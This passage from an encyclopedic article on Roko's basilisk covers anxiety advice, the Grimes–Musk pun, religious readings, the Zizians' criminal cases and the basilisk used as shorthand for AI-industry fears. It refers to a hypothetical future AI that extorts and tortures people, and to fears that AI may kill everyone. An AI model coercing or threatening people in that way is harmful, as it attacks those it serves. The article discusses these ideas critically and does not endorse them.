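- See a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and don't go away. Raemon's offhand guess was that depression or anxiety needing treatment plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month.

One reader added that a therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to help someone who is anxious about it, which matters because very few therapists will have heard of it.

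Another reader, who had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months, was mainly afraid of having already thought about it in too much detail. Yudkowsky's original warning could easily make this fear worse, because a frightened person who believes that detailed thought creates the danger will want to check how detailed their thoughts have been, which means thinking about the extortionist again. The reader also found Critch's essay on acausal norms slightly scary, although Raemon had recommended it as a calmer way to think about the subject.

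A third reader objected that frightened people would resent being told to move on by someone who hadn't answered their argument. Raemon took this seriously, partly because they both faced a similar problem with other risks from AI. Raemon thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and accepts that a newcomer may find the arguments for that as bewildering as those for acausal extortion. Someone who understands neither subject can't easily tell which fear is reasonable.

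Raemon called this advice first guesses and had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. Most of it is ordinary advice for anxiety and unlikely to do harm, but a moderator's impressions aren't enough to establish how well it works for this fear.

### Grimes, Musk and a pun

By 2015 the basilisk had its own Reddit forum, where people posted solutions to it. That year the Canadian singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". The name is a pun on Roko's basilisk and rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. Grimes said the character was doomed to eternal torture by an AI, but was also a bit like Marie Antoinette.

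In 2018 Elon Musk, whom Roko had mentioned in his original post, made the same pun as Grimes on Twitter and got in touch with her. She later said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. They began a relationship, and news sites covering it explained the basilisk to millions of people who had never heard of LessWrong.

The couple shared a pun about the thought experiment, which is no evidence that either of them believed the argument, but headlines often credited the thought experiment itself with bringing them together. Later that year, a press release for Grimes's song "We Appreciate Power" included a joke that listening to it would make future AI rulers less likely to delete fans' children. The joke left out everything that made Roko's argument interesting to decision theorists.

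The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* compares the basilisk with Newcomb's problem. The comparison is flawed because a player facing Newcomb's predictor only has to know that the predictor is accurate, while someone facing the basilisk also has to predict the AI.

The basilisk has since appeared in other fiction. In 2018, a theatre festival in Washington included a play named after it, and a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* refers to it.

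### Is it a religious idea?

Beth Singler reads the affair as an example of implicit religion, scholars' term for secular commitments that take a religious form. Her article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* discusses the argument's debt to older religious arguments, the community's reaction, and the expectation that the Singularity, a future explosion of machine intelligence, will be a being with a will of its own.

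Singler finds the LessWrong members' return to religious stories significant because they wanted to perfect human rationality and treated religion as its opposite. In an interview for The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, she said it was interesting to see an openly secular community adopt such ideas. She studies how a group draws the line between what it counts as religious and what it counts as rational, and doesn't try to decide whether Roko's argument is valid.

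The reaction to Roko's post supports her reading at least as well as the post's argument does, because both parts of it are familiar from the history of religion. Yudkowsky declared the post too dangerous to read, and readers worried that just knowing about it would expose them to punishment.

A LessWrong user had suggested a reply in 2015, before Singler's article came out, saying that people misunderstood Roko partly because it is tempting to mistake a strange new idea for the nearest religious one. Singler's summary does resemble the popular version of the argument more than Roko's. She describes the AI as inevitable, whereas Roko hoped that people would choose to build a different one. His is not a conventional religious position, since it is like hearing about hell and concluding that nobody should create God.

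This reply is effective against the claim that Roko was preaching obedience to a machine. It is weaker against Singler's broader point, because a community can borrow religious ideas without accepting every argument that uses them. But resemblance to religion isn't evidence that a belief is false. Some people predicted the end of the world for religious reasons long before nuclear weapons existed, and their predictions don't make nuclear weapons any less dangerous.

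In *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, Isbrücker (2024) suggests that focusing only on the most extreme hopes and fears about AI may hide more important facts about it.

### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The basilisk returned to the news in 2025 because of Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had belonged to the rationalist community around San Francisco. The authorities have linked six deaths to a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, and describe LaSota as its apparent leader. The New York Times reported that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

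This is almost the reverse of what Roko described. His AI was benevolent and punished people for doing too little to save the world, while LaSota's AIs were hostile and would punish her for trying to save it. She seems to have taken the general idea of a future AI that punishes people and reached her own conclusion about what it would want. The two versions are a real example of the problem of opposite demands.

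The passage shows what LaSota said she had believed, and there is no good reason to think it explains anyone's death. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* draws on court documents and testimony to describe the group's apparent beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, but doesn't mention the basilisk. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, told The New York Times that there was a wider problem. She thought that expecting AI either to bring utopia or to kill everybody already takes people partway towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

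In February 2026, seven members of the group were in jail awaiting trial. LaSota is not charged with any of the killings. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 with Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, after a landowner found them living in trucks on his property. Federal prosecutors accuse her of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive. She has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 15 years in prison, according to Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on 12 November that she would represent herself.

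LaSota, Zajko and Blank also faced state charges in Maryland involving guns, LSD and trespassing. The court postponed that trial from February to June 2026. Ngo says in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a report openly hostile to the group, that LaSota's state case was suspended in August.

The other cases concern the deaths themselves:

- In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with killing her parents in 2022. They don't believe she acted alone, as Ramer, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported. Zajko had earlier denied any role.
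- In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the Border Patrol agent David Maland in January 2025, and could face the death penalty. Her companion, Felix Bauckholt, died in the same shooting. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that the judge was unhappy with the slow exchange of evidence and set another hearing for 23 November.
- In California, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham are charged over a 2022 attack on their landlord, Curtis Lind, during which another member of the group, Emma Borhanian, died. Maximilian Snyder is charged with killing Lind in January 2025. As of February 2026, the court had suspended Dao's case while it considered whether Dao was fit to stand trial. Dao's lawyer says that Dao is not guilty.

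### A shorthand for what AI people believe

Writers have also started using the basilisk to explain the motives of people in the technology industry. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko’s basilisk* (2025) tries to explain why the investor Peter Thiel talks about an approaching catastrophe. The title states that Thiel embraced the idea, but the blogger reaches this conclusion because no other explanation comes to mind. It is a guess that would need some statement or action by Thiel to support it.

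*What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko's essay in Defector, compares the AI industry's predictions of doom to Roko's basilisk. It responds to social media posts by two Anthropic researchers, one of whom had just resigned, saying that AI might kill everyone. Burneko notes that most people who make such predictions keep building AI. He thinks they want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people argue about how to develop it and stop asking whether they should. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, which he describes as an invitation to give up on human choice and obey an imagined future.

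The basilisk is poor evidence that people in the industry treat AI as inevitable, though Burneko may be right that some do. The researchers' posts he quotes are about extinction and don't mention a machine that rewards its helpers and punishes everyone else. People may keep working at an AI company for other reasons, such as money, curiosity or the belief that a more careless company would otherwise build advanced AI first.

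Burneko responds to the basilisk by arguing that people can decide together not to build such a machine. Roko had reached much the same conclusion in 2010 about the AI he had described, when he sided with the people who opposed it.
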